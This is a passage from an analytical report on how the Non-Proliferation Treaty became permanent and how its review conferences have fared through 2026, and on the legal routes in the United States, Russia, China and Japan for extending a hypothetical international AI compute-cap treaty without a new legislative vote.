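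Supporters of permanence offered stronger reviews to replace the lost vote, under the slogan "permanence with accountability." Dhanapala (2000), who had presided over the conference, insisted that the members had not extended the treaty unconditionally, and Iran called the extension "conditional." Rauf and Johnson explain that the accompanying promises were not legal conditions, though Dhanapala and Iran had a point politically.

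### Reviews from 2000 to 2022

Members have held six review conferences since 1995, and only two have agreed on a substantive outcome.

| Conference | Agreement | Main result or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen practical steps toward disarmament |
| 2005 | No | The United States, Iran and Egypt clashed over the agenda and earlier commitments |
| 2010 | Yes | A 64-point action plan and a planned conference on the Middle East |
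| 2015 | No | The United States rejected a proposal for the Middle East conference |
| 2022 | No | Russia rejected references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant |
| 2026 | No | The United States and Iran disagreed over wording on Iran |

In 2000, the nuclear powers gave an unequivocal undertaking to eliminate their arsenals. Potter and Bidgood (2025), in *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, credit the New Agenda Coalition, a small group of countries pressing for disarmament, with mediating disputes in the negotiations. The agreed steps included preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and bringing the nuclear test ban into force. The United States gave notice of leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty less than two years later, and the test ban is still not in force. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, counts nine countries holding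 out on the ban, including the United States, China and Russia.

The 2005 conference spent more than half of its four weeks on procedural disputes, partly because a new American administration did not want to reaffirm what its predecessor had accepted in 2000.

Members reached consensus again in 2010, but only on future actions, not on how well they had kept their promises. The text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) labels the review of past performance as the president's own responsibility. The agreed actions included a conference in 2012 on ridding the Middle East of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. That conference never met, and a proposal to revive it led to the deadlock in 2015.

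The next review took place in August 2022, two years late because of the pandemic. Russia alone blocked agreement, over wording on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which its forces had seized that March.

### The third failure in a row

The 2026 NPT review conference opened in New York in late April, during a fragile ceasefire between Iran and the United States. American and Israeli forces had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and a second war had begun in February. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that on the first day, the United States objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of 35 vice presidents, a largely ceremonial post.

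The conference's president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a draft early to allow more time for bargaining. He cut it from 13 pages to eight by removing passages that governments opposed. Russian objections apparently led him to drop paragraphs on North Korea's nuclear weapons and on safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant. The draft also lost a paragraph on nuclear sharing and extended deterrence, under which countries rely on an ally's nuclear weapons (Sethi and Samudra, 2026). France had recently announced nuclear cooperation with eight European partners.

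The five nuclear powers disagreed about almost everything else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. They would not promise to begin negotiations or even to hold urgent discussions. The last draft called only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks.

The first draft had also included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists this among the passages that later drafts removed or weakened. China told the 1995 conference much the same thing, and Algeria welcomed assurances from the main nuclear powers that making the treaty permanent would not preserve their monopoly. Members who had relied on those assurances could not get them into the final draft in 2026.

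They did have one success. A large majority kept wording in support of the test ban, despite American attempts to delete it.

Viet issued the last draft at midnight as the final day began. Only one paragraph was still in brackets, which mark unfinished text, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026). The paragraph expressed serious concern about violations of inspection agreements and ended by stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and complained that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities, as an earlier version had.

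Viet could have put the draft forward and forced one of them to block it publicly. He declined, saying he wanted to remain neutral and that several sections lacked consensus. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. Kimball puts more of the blame on the American demands. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that another dispute might have made the conference fail anyway, which seems likely. Japan, South Korea and several European countries were unhappy with the deletions, and Elbahtimy found many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to such a weak text.

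In the closing session, the United States proposed adopting the section on stronger reviews as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it. The section would have required only that the nuclear powers discuss their reports on carrying out the treaty. They would have done so in a private meeting, and only during the next review cycle, which ends with a conference in 2031.

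### Why a review cannot compel anyone

One country can stop a review conference from agreeing because members decide by consensus. Consensus is a tradition, as Potter and Bidgood point out, and the rules have allowed votes since 1975. Voting would make it easier to adopt a text, but it would not make the nuclear powers obey it. A majority could approve a disarmament timetable in 2031 over the nuclear powers' opposition, but those powers could carry on as before because a review produces political commitments rather than legal ones. To make a timetable binding, members would have to amend the treaty, which requires the approval of all five nuclear powers.

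The treaty's enforcement is also lopsided. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, notes that the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has found six countries in breach of their inspection agreements. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions for such breaches. But the treaty has no provisions for verifying disarmament, and each of the five nuclear powers can veto Security Council sanctions.

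A failed review leaves every legal obligation in place, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded members after the 2026 conference. This protects the treaty from deadlock, which is what supporters of permanence wanted. But a nuclear power that blocks an agreement therefore risks only embarrassment, and in 2026 Viet spared everyone that embarrassment.

The stronger reviews have produced little accountability. Since 2000, the last preparatory meeting before each conference has been supposed to seek agreement on recommendations, but none has ended in agreement. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *Permanence with Accountability* says that 25 years of effort have not persuaded the nuclear powers to report more fully on what they are doing.

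### Whether a renewal vote would have worked better

The reviews did not replace the lost leverage, but that leverage may have been weak. The NPT was temporary for its first 25 years, and this did little to restrain the nuclear powers. By Malaysia's own figures, the two largest arsenals held 38,700 warheads in 1970 and 40,000 in 1995, while the other three nuclear powers increased theirs from 400 to almost 1,200. The two largest arsenals had peaked at a much higher level in the 1980s.

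Since the NPT became permanent, the world total of nuclear warheads has fallen to roughly 12,000. Most of that reduction resulted from the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow, not from the treaty's permanence. Wan (2026) writes in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* that reductions have stagnated over the past decade.

The approach of the 1995 vote had a clearer effect. The United States made its concessions on nuclear testing, and negotiators in Geneva agreed that March on a mandate for talks to ban the production of nuclear material for weapons. The 1996 deadline for the test ban was the only target date among the conference's disarmament commitments, and negotiators met it. The ban on nuclear material had no deadline, and no treaty has followed. Countries that wanted disarmament got more from the dated promise than from the general ones, although the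 deadline was only part of the reason because the test ban talks were already well advanced.

Under the rolling extension that Indonesia and Malaysia supported, 96 of the treaty's 191 members would have had to vote to end it. Such a vote is hard to imagine, because most members value the treaty for restraining their neighbors. Ending it would have hurt them at least as much as it hurt the nuclear powers, which would still have had their own weapons. The threat of ending it might have won some concessions from a worried American government, as it did in 1995, but would have become less convincing each time members renewed the treaty.

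### Protest without departure

Dissatisfied countries have mostly stayed in the NPT and protested by creating another treaty, the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Its first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration and nine decisions, all adopted by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence." South Africa, whose proposals helped make the NPT permanent, presided over the conference. The nuclear powers did not attend, which made consensus easier but meant that the conference could not commit them to anything.

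The NPT's membership record is more encouraging. The treaty had 178 members when the conference opened in 1995 and now has 191, despite Nigeria's fear that permanence would deter others from joining. India, Israel and Pakistan remain outside, but no country has withdrawn since North Korea did. NTI credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states.

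Yet a country can lose faith in the bargain without leaving. It can rely more heavily on an ally's weapons, or acquire the means to build its own quickly. Wan sees a risk that the treaty "simply fades into irrelevance." *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), from the British research group BASIC, similarly argues that the treaty keeps its legal force while losing political legitimacy, because the nuclear powers demand restraint from others without showing it themselves. Permanence has preserved the ban on new nuclear states far better than it has held the nuclear powers to their side of the bargain.

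### What weaker parties would want from an AI agreement

An AI agreement would create a similar imbalance if it let the United States and China keep capabilities that other countries gave up. Even a uniform compute cap would leave those two with the most chips and the strongest existing models. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, they would also control the council that sets the limits.

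Other countries would have the most leverage before they accepted permanent limits. Afterward, most would have even less than NPT members do, because many industrial countries could build a nuclear weapon but few could credibly threaten to train a frontier AI model. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan are in a stronger position, since their companies supply chips or the machines that make them.

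The NPT's history suggests that the weaker parties should get four things into the binding text first:

- **Dates.** A promise by the leading countries to share the benefits of AI, or to reduce their chip stocks, should have a deadline.
- **Equal inspections.** Inspectors should have the same access to American and Chinese data centers as to everyone else's.
- **Protection for inspected sites.** A country that discloses where its chips are also tells its rivals what to bomb. Iran could not get the 2026 review to condemn attacks on its inspected facilities, so a promise not to attack such sites should come before the inspections begin.
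- **A consequence for missed deadlines.** It should take effect automatically, because the leading countries could block any decision that required their consent.

The consequence for breaking a promise is the hardest part to design. If it released other countries from the cap, they could punish the United States and China only by making AI more dangerous for everyone, including themselves. NPT members faced the same difficulty while that treaty was temporary.

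Drafters could avoid this by making the ban permanent and the privileges temporary. Suppose a treaty permanently capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP in every country, but let the United States and China train models with up to 10²⁵ FLOP for safety research. Their exemption would lapse after five years unless a majority of the other members voted to renew it. If the vote deadlocked, both countries would return to the common cap, and nobody's limit would rise. The other members could then press for the benefits they had been promised without risking their own safety.

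The United States and China might reject such a clause, as the nuclear powers rejected a disarmament timetable in 1995, or they might accept it and then ignore the vote. They might still agree if they badly wanted permanent restraint from everyone else. If they refused, the other countries would at least learn, before it was too late to decline to sign, that the two leaders expected to keep their advantage for good.

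## Legal routes to extension without a new vote

A clause that continues an AI cap after its first term achieves little if national law requires the legislature to approve the extension. Each country decides when its legislature must vote, so the same extension can be routine in one country and face a contested ratification vote in another.

The hardest case is the United States, where a president who wants to prolong a limit could avoid a second two-thirds vote in the Senate in four ways:

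| Route | Example | Who has to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension under a clause the Senate approved | New START in 2021 | The president and the other government | Legally binding |
| Parallel political declarations | SALT I missile limits after 1977 | The president and the other government | Not legally binding |
| Executive agreement authorized by Congress | SALT I itself in 1972 | The president and a majority of both houses | Legally binding |
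| Adjustment by a treaty body | Montreal Protocol | The parties together | Binding on governments, but on companies only through a statute |

### Where extension ends and amendment begins

*Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a Congressional Research Service study for the Senate, explains that American presidents generally submit treaty extensions for the Senate's advice and consent because prolonging a treaty is considered a change to it. Even short extensions have gone through this process. In 1981, the Senate consented to an eight-month extension so that the United States could keep using military bases in Spain while the two countries negotiated a new arrangement.

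The State Department has also refused to make such changes on its own. France once gave notice that it would end a commercial convention of 1822, then asked to extend it three months at a time until a replacement was ready. The department replied that this would modify the convention, and the two governments made a new treaty instead. When Italy proposed that the members of a treaty commission serve indefinitely rather than for five years, the department again insisted on a new treaty. A five-year compute cap with no extension clause would meet the same objection, because removing its end date would be an amendment, which would need 67 votes if every senator were present.

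A treaty can avoid the need for a new Senate vote by providing for its own extension. Governments extended the International Wheat Agreement of 1971 more than half a dozen times, and presidents routinely sent extensions of such commodity agreements to the Senate. The 1986 agreement that replaced it in 1988 let members add two years at a time by mutual consent, without formal ratification. The main question is therefore whether the text that senators approved gives someone the power to prolong the limit, and for how long.

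### Extension under an approved clause

New START's text allowed the parties to extend it, though only for five years. The two governments did so in 2021 through diplomatic notes, which the U.S. Department of State later published. Together, the notes formed a new agreement, which American law treated as an executive agreement based on a treaty. Presidents can make such agreements without another Senate vote unless the Senate has demanded one.

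Avoiding a new Senate vote probably saved the treaty. Reif and Bugos report that most Republican lawmakers criticized the extension, and Republicans held half the Senate seats. Biden would have needed at least 17 of their votes within 16 days of taking office.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's extension in 1995 also relied on consent that the Senate had given in advance, but a conference of the parties made the decision instead of the president. Senators could only express an opinion, and in March 1995 they adopted a resolution supporting indefinite and unconditional extension. The Congressional Record's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) contains their speeches from 11 May, the day the treaty became permanent. Senator William Roth claimed some of the credit for the Senate's resolution. Strom Thurmond, one of 15 senators who had voted against the treaty in 1969, now favored extending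 it but took no position on whether the extension should be indefinite. He regretted that the Clinton administration had not sought stronger enforcement, which he could have proposed as a condition if the extension had needed the Senate's consent.

Roth described the March resolution as unanimous, so the Senate would probably have consented to a permanent treaty in 1995 anyway. The approved clause mattered much more in 2021, when the president had little time and faced an opposition large enough to block a treaty.

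An AI agreement could improve on New START by allowing repeated extensions. But senators would then know that a five-year cap might last for decades, and some who would accept five years might vote against the agreement.

### Parallel political declarations

A president can also keep observing a limit after it has legally expired. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022), the 1972 agreement froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missiles on land and on submarines for five years while the two countries negotiated a successor. They were still negotiating in October 1977, when the freeze was due to end. Washington and Moscow declared that they intended to do nothing inconsistent with the agreement, but they did not extend it.

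The State Department and Michael Glennon, the lawyer for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, concluded that these declarations were not an international agreement. Glennon reasoned that the governments had not bargained for an exchange of promises and did not intend to create an agreement, so there were no "parties."

Their conclusion mattered because of an arms control law that Congress passed in 1961. The current version, 22 U.S.C. 2573 (*Policy formulation*), prohibits action under any Act that would "obligate" the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner," unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress passes further legislation. A binding extension of the missile freeze would have required one of these, but a statement of intent required neither because it creates no obligation.

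The two governments used the same method for SALT II, the successor they signed in 1979. The Senate never voted on it because the Soviet Union intervened in Afghanistan, but both sides made a political commitment to respect its limits. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* reports that President Ronald Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking that commitment. In June 1985, he nevertheless said that the United States would continue its restraint if the Soviet Union showed comparable restraint.

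Declarations would work less well for a compute cap, because a president commands American missile forces but not the private companies that train most of the leading AI models. Declaring that the United States intended to respect an expired cap would give the president no new authority over those companies. They might comply voluntarily, but a company that expected to gain from a larger training run could refuse, and the president would then have to ask Congress for a law.

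It is also unclear whether 22 U.S.C. 2573 would apply to an AI agreement. A cap on commercial training would not seem to limit the armed forces or armaments, but a cap that also covered models for the Pentagon might limit both. Even if the statute did not apply, the president would need a legal basis for a binding agreement.

Governments that choose declarations should also word them carefully. In 1974, the International Court of Justice ruled that France had legally bound itself by publicly announcing that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific, even though it had signed no agreement to do so. The court looked at whether France had intended to commit itself, so a government that does not want to be bound should describe its declaration as a policy that it may change.

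### An agreement authorized by both houses

Congress can authorize a binding executive agreement by ordinary legislation, which is how the United States originally accepted the missile freeze. President Nixon submitted the 1972 agreement to both houses, and they approved it by joint resolution. He sent the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty from the same summit to the Senate as a treaty.

In 1996, the White House asked whether Congress could also authorize a substantial change to an existing treaty in this way. The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) concluded that it could, even for an arms control treaty. The argument has four steps:

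1. A treaty can create rules in American law, and it also creates obligations toward other countries.
2. Congress can override a treaty's rules in American law by passing a later statute, as the Supreme Court has long held.
3. The statute does not end the obligations toward other countries, but those countries can agree to change them.
4. The president can make that agreement if Congress authorizes it, because the president's powers over foreign affairs then combine with Congress's powers over war, peace and defense.

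The department also pointed out that 22 U.S.C. 2573 treats legislation as an alternative to a treaty. This reasoning would allow many changes larger than extending an AI cap.

However, the precedents are weaker than the logic. The 1972 missile freeze was a new agreement rather than a change to an existing treaty. So were the department's examples from the 1970s and 1980s, in which the United States helped monitor peace between Egypt and Israel. The department's clearest case of a changed treaty dates from 1953, when President Eisenhower gave up American rights over the Amami Islands under the peace treaty with Japan. Congress had not authorized this beforehand and accepted it only implicitly, in a law passed seven years later. In 2001, the Congressional Research Service found no case in which an executive agreement authorized by Congress had amended or extended a treaty. The executive branch's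 own lawyers also wrote the 1996 opinion, and some scholars, including Laurence Tribe, argue that certain agreements must go through the Senate as treaties.

The opinion is more cautious about what presidents can do alone, noting that even if a president may end a treaty without Congress, it does not follow that the president may add to the country's obligations under it. Keeping a cap in force beyond its agreed end would add to those obligations.

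Legislation may not be much easier to pass than a treaty. A joint resolution usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, only seven fewer than a treaty needs when all senators are present. It also needs a majority in the House of Representatives, which does not vote on treaty approval.

A bigger advantage is that Congress can authorize an agreement before the executive branch concludes it (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Congress could therefore pass one law that approves a five-year compute cap and lets the president extend it for further five-year periods without another vote.

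Congress could reserve a chance to stop an extension by requiring the president to submit each one for review, as it has done for some trade and nuclear energy agreements. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one house of Congress cannot overturn executive action by its own vote. To block an extension that the president supported, Congress would normally have to pass a law and then override the president's veto by a two-thirds vote in each house. Opponents of the cap would then need the two-thirds majority that its supporters usually need.

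Congress can also set the conditions for renewal. A 1976 fishing law required the State Department to negotiate agreements with other countries and prohibited it from renewing or extending any that did not meet certain conditions. Congress later approved several extensions by statute, including one with South Korea in 1987. An AI law could similarly permit extensions only if inspectors had full access to Chinese data centers.

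### Adjustments by a treaty body

Some treaties let the parties change technical limits without a formal amendment. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, whose parties can adjust how quickly each listed chemical must be phased out. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority can adopt an adjustment that binds all parties. Adding a new class of chemicals requires an amendment, which is why the Kigali Amendment went to the US Senate.

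When Congress wrote the protocol into the Clean Air Act in 1990, it defined the protocol to include later adjustments. In 1997, the parties adjusted the protocol to end the production of methyl bromide, a pesticide, in developed countries by 2005, with exceptions for critical uses. Congress then told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to phase out methyl bromide, but no faster than the protocol required as of 21 October 1998. Congress thus accepted the new schedule but protected American farmers from any stricter one the parties might adopt later.

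The leading American case on the powers of treaty bodies arose from a dispute over the exceptions. In March 2004, the parties allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons of methyl bromide for critical uses in 2005. American companies could produce or import 7,659 tons and were to take the rest from existing stocks. The parties had also decided that countries should allow new production only if stocks were insufficient, and only after taking every feasible step to reduce use.

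The EPA authorized the full amount. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. It argued that American stocks were large enough to replace some of the new production, and that the EPA had violated the parties' decisions.

The group lost in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that the parties' decisions were not law under the Clean Air Act and that American courts could not enforce them. If they were law, the court reasoned, Congress would have handed its power to an international body, or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature or the Senate's consent. The court gave the example of a treaty to save fuel whose members later agree at a meeting to lower highway speed limits to 45 miles per hour. Nobody would think that American speed limits had changed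 as a result, it said. The parties' decisions were political commitments, which other governments could enforce only by negotiation.

The ruling did not affect the protocol's adjustments. The EPA and the environmental group accepted that the decisions on critical uses were not adjustments, and Congress had expressly included adjustments in the statute. But the court's worry about giving lawmaking power to an international body could apply to adjustments too. One of the three judges, Harry Edwards, wrote separately to stress how narrow the holding was.

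Enforcing a compute cap in the United States would depend on the same kind of drafting. Suppose a treaty body lowered the cap from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³ FLOP. If Congress had prohibited training above the treaty's limit "as adjusted," the lower cap would apply to American companies, though a developer that had to abandon an expensive training run might well challenge the statute in court. If the statute named 10²⁴ FLOP instead, the United States would have accepted the lower cap internationally but could not enforce it against a developer that trained a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

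If the statute expired after five years, Congress would have to vote again to enforce the cap, even if the treaty continued automatically. A treaty meant to last without another vote therefore needs a domestic law that lasts as long as the treaty does.

Drafters could not safely treat the treaty's duration as a technical detail. In 1980, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee accepted a simplified procedure for updating a convention on dumping waste at sea, but only for technical provisions. It also expected the executive branch to report proposed changes before they took effect, so that the committee could object. If a treaty body used its power over technical limits to make a five-year cap permanent, it would almost certainly provoke the Senate. Parties that wanted the body to have this power would have to grant it explicitly in the original treaty.

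### The fight over the ABM Treaty

In the 1990s, Congress worked hard to keep control over changes to the ABM Treaty, which restricted defenses against long-range missiles. After the Soviet Union broke up, the Clinton administration negotiated two agreements on the treaty. The succession agreement made Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine parties in place of the Soviet Union. The demarcation agreement clarified which defenses against shorter-range missiles the treaty allowed. Interceptors with speeds up to 3 kilometers per second would be legal as long as nobody tested them against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometers per second or farther than 3,500 kilometers.

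Congress had already provided by law in October 1994 that an agreement substantively modifying the ABM Treaty could bind the United States only if the president made it through the treaty process. A February 1996 law restricted spending on a demarcation agreement, though approval of the agreement by statute would have been enough to satisfy that law.

The White House explained its position in a report to Congress in November 1996 and attached the Justice Department's opinion. It argued that the succession agreement made no substantive change, because presidents have long decided which new states inherit a treaty. It also worried that a Senate vote would encourage parliaments elsewhere to reopen settled questions of succession. The administration conceded that the demarcation agreement was a substantive change but argued that Congress could approve it by statute.

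Spring (1997), in *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run*, disputed both claims. Spring worked for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and objected to the new limits on missile defense as well as the procedure. But some of the criticism was hard to answer. The succession agreement turned a treaty between two countries into one among five, and only one of the four new parties could have a missile defense site. The other 11 former Soviet republics would have no obligations under the treaty. Spring also noted that the Justice Department had answered a general question about the Constitution, while the 1994 law required the treaty process for the ABM Treaty in particular.

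The Senate won by using its vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention as leverage. The administration wanted the convention approved, and in negotiations over that vote it agreed to submit both the demarcation agreement and the Flank Document as treaties. The Flank Document let Russia keep more military equipment in certain border regions than a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed. The administration had hoped to get that document through both houses by majority vote.

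When the Senate approved the Flank Document in May 1997, it required President Clinton to certify that he would submit any agreement adding parties to the ABM Treaty to the Senate as well. Clinton protested that the Constitution left this matter to the president, but gave the certification. Four former Soviet states and the United States signed the ABM agreements that September. Clinton had not sent them to the Senate by November 2000, and they never took effect.

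The administration gave way before any court could rule, so the dispute left open whether the Justice Department was right about the Constitution. But it showed that a president may need the Senate's cooperation on other matters too much to insist on a legal shortcut. A president who extended an AI cap by statute could face the same pressure if senators were holding up another treaty or important nominations.

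### Conditions that demand a later vote

Senators can require a future vote when they first approve a treaty. The United States signed a treaty on arbitration with other American countries in 1929, but the Senate took until 1935 to consent on terms the president would accept. Even then, it insisted on approving each agreement to send a particular dispute to arbitration.

A promise from the executive branch can have the same effect. The North Atlantic Treaty allows its members, by unanimous agreement, to invite other European countries to join, and its text does not mention a new Senate vote. In 1949, the secretary of state assured senators that President Truman would treat the admission of each new member as a new treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee declared that this promise bound Truman's successors too. Later presidents have submitted each enlargement of the alliance to the Senate.

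Since 1988, the Senate has also given much more weight to what officials say at hearings. The Reagan administration had claimed that the ABM Treaty permitted tests of new kinds of missile defenses, contrary to what earlier officials had told the Senate. In response, the Senate attached a condition to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It required that the treaty be interpreted as the president and the Senate had both understood it when the Senate consented, an understanding that included what officials had told senators. A president could adopt a different interpretation only with the Senate's consent or through a statute.

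In 1996, the Justice Department cited the condition's reference to a statute to support its argument that both houses could approve changes to a treaty. The Senate responded in 1997 by declaring that the condition did not authorize the president to amend treaties with majority approval from both houses. It then began attaching both the condition and this declaration to its approval of other treaties.

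This could easily create problems for an administration seeking support for an AI agreement. If the secretary of state told a hearing that a compute cap would end after five years unless the Senate voted again, a later president would struggle to extend it without a vote, even if the text allowed it. To avoid this, officials would have to describe the extension clause plainly from the beginning, although that might lose them votes.

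Senators who wanted a second vote would need a different condition for each kind of clause. If an extension required the president's agreement, as New START's did, they could prohibit the president from agreeing without the Senate's consent. That would not prevent an extension that happened automatically or by a majority vote of the parties, because the president would not have to do anything. For those treaties, they could require the president to give notice of withdrawal unless the Senate approved continued membership, although it is unsettled how far the Senate can control a president's decision to leave a treaty. A reservation limiting American participation to five years would be safer. The other parties would see it before the treaty took effect, and China could refuse to accept a cap that might bind it but not the United States after five years.

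### Russia's one-day approval

Russian law required parliament to approve the New START extension, though the US Senate did not have to consider it. Parliament must ratify arms control agreements, and Moscow treated the exchange of notes as a new agreement. The Kremlin submitted the bill on 26 January 2021. Reif and Bugos report that officials had warned parliament might need weeks or months, but each chamber approved the bill in less than a day. Putin signed it on 29 January.

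The notes allowed for this difference in procedure by making the extension take effect only after both governments had confirmed that their internal procedures were complete. Both confirmed this two days before the treaty would have expired. The procedure worked because Putin wanted the extension and parliament did not resist him. In the 1990s, Russia's parliament was much more independent, and it took more than seven years to approve START II.

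An AI agreement should allow for the party slowest to approve an extension, since approval that one government can give at once may take months in another country. The parties could set a deadline for deciding on an extension one year before the cap expires, or keep the cap in force provisionally while a legislature considers the extension. In the United States, provisional application would need a legal basis, which the original treaty could supply.

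### China and Japan

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties. It is a smaller body that acts for the legislature between annual sessions. A 1990 law on treaty procedure requires its approval for several kinds of agreement, including political treaties, agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law, and any agreement that the parties have made subject to ratification. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many others. A compute cap with the United States would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee, because it would be politically important and China might have to change its laws to enforce it.

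The 1990 law requires amendments and withdrawals to follow the same procedure as the original treaty, but has no separate rule for extensions. The natural reading is that removing a treaty's end date would need the Standing Committee's approval again, while automatic renewal would not, because the committee has already ratified the renewal clause. The friendship treaty between China and Russia fits this reading. The Standing Committee ratified it in 2001, and the two presidents announced its extension in joint statements in 2021 and 2026. It is less clear whether the committee would have to approve an extension that needed a fresh agreement, like New START's. The parties could settle this by stating in the treaty that governments may extend it without ratifying it again.

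In China, the formal vote is a smaller obstacle than the Communist Party leadership's decision, because the Standing Committee does not independently check treaties that the leadership supports. A clause that avoids another vote would therefore protect an AI agreement more from American politics than from Chinese politics, and Beijing might regard it as a concession that mainly helps Washington.

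Japan's experience shows how much a continuation clause can matter when a treaty is deeply unpopular. Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi signed the revised security treaty with the United States in January 1960. Many Japanese feared that it would draw the country into an American war. In May, police removed Socialist lawmakers who were trying to block a vote in the lower house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, and the government's supporters approved the treaty shortly after midnight. The upper house did not act, so under the constitution the approval became final 30 days later. Huge protests filled Tokyo in the meantime. The government had to call off a visit by President Eisenhower, and Kishi announced his resignation on the day the treaty took effect.

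In June 1970, when either government could first give notice to end the US-Japan security treaty, hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated against it. Prime Minister Eisaku Satō's government didn't need a new vote to keep the treaty, because the Diet had approved the continuation clause in 1960. It announced that Japan would stay in.

Japan's later rules follow the same principle. In 1974, Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ōhira told the Diet that the government would seek its approval for agreements that required new laws or spending, and for politically important agreements that needed ratification. The government could make agreements on its own if they stayed within a treaty, law or budget that the Diet had already approved. Under these rules, a Japanese government could probably extend an AI cap under an existing clause without a vote, but it would need the Diet's approval if the extension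 required a new inspection agency or stricter laws for companies.

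## Whether avoiding the legislature weakens the commitment

Letting a president avoid a second Senate vote may have a drawback, because a vote shows other governments how much support a promise has at home. China would learn more about American intentions if 67 senators voted to keep a compute cap than if the cap renewed automatically while Washington was focused on other issues. The closest evidence on whether this matters is a comparison of treaties with executive agreements.

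### How long treaties and executive agreements last

Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, studied 7,966 agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012. Only 5 percent were treaties approved by two thirds of the Senate. The rest were executive agreements, most of which Congress had authorized by ordinary law. The data come from the State Department's annual list of agreements in force, and Nyarko counted an agreement as ended if it dropped off the list from one year to the next. About a fifth of the agreements ended during the period.

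Nyarko used survival analysis, a method from medical research that estimates how likely a patient who has lived this long is to die in the next period. It can include agreements that were still in force when the data ended, counting each as having lasted at least that long. The main model has this form:

yearly risk of ending = baseline risk × e^(b × T + other factors)

T is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, so a negative b means treaties are less likely to end. The other factors include the president who signed the agreement, its subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate.

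In every version of the model, Nyarko estimated that treaties were less likely to end than executive agreements. Nyarko gives the typical example of a defense agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan. It would have had about a 14 percent chance of ending by the close of the study period as a treaty, compared with 40 percent as an executive agreement. The gap remained even when Nyarko dropped the shortest-lived 10 percent of executive agreements, in case presidents had made those without Congress.

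Nyarko argues that a treaty works as a signal that lets other governments tell a president's serious promises from casual ones. Winning two thirds of the Senate takes time and concessions, so only a president who means to keep a promise will go through it.

If this is right, the gap should be wider when the president has little support in the Senate, because a treaty is then harder to get approved. An earlier version of Nyarko's paper tested this. A treaty's yearly risk of ending was 27 percent of an executive agreement's when support was low (b = −1.315) and 31 percent when support was high (b = −1.171). The difference is small but in the predicted direction, and Nyarko called the test preliminary. The president's party usually held between 45 and 55 Senate seats, so a treaty needed votes from the other party even when support was high.

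### What the comparison cannot separate

Presidents may choose the treaty form for commitments they already expect to last. If so, the Senate vote would not be the cause of the agreement's durability. The signaling explanation is partly consistent with this, since it holds that the vote is evidence of how committed a president already is. That president will also be out of office for most of the life of a permanent treaty.

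Koremenos objects that Nyarko left out the most important variable, how long the parties intended the agreement to last. Among the 76 American agreements in Koremenos's dataset, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have an end date. If a three-year agreement to sell surplus cotton ends on schedule after all the cotton is delivered, Nyarko counts it the same way as a treaty that a president abandons. Koremenos adds that some permanent treaties last because they require very little, and that the convention against racial discrimination, for example, required less change from the United States than the temporary coffee agreements did.

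The State Department's list also does not record why an agreement ended. Swaine points out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that the other party may have left, or both parties may have replaced the agreement with a better one. An agreement can also stay on the list for decades while the parties ignore it.

Swaine also doubts that presidents choose treaties to reassure other countries. Nyarko cites SALT II, the 1979 missile treaty, as a case where the Soviet Union wanted a treaty, but Swaine finds that the pressure came from the US Senate. Senators also demanded a treaty in 2002, when Russia wanted binding limits on nuclear warheads. If senators insist on a vote mainly for agreements with large and lasting effects, treaties will outlast executive agreements even if the vote itself does not make them more durable.

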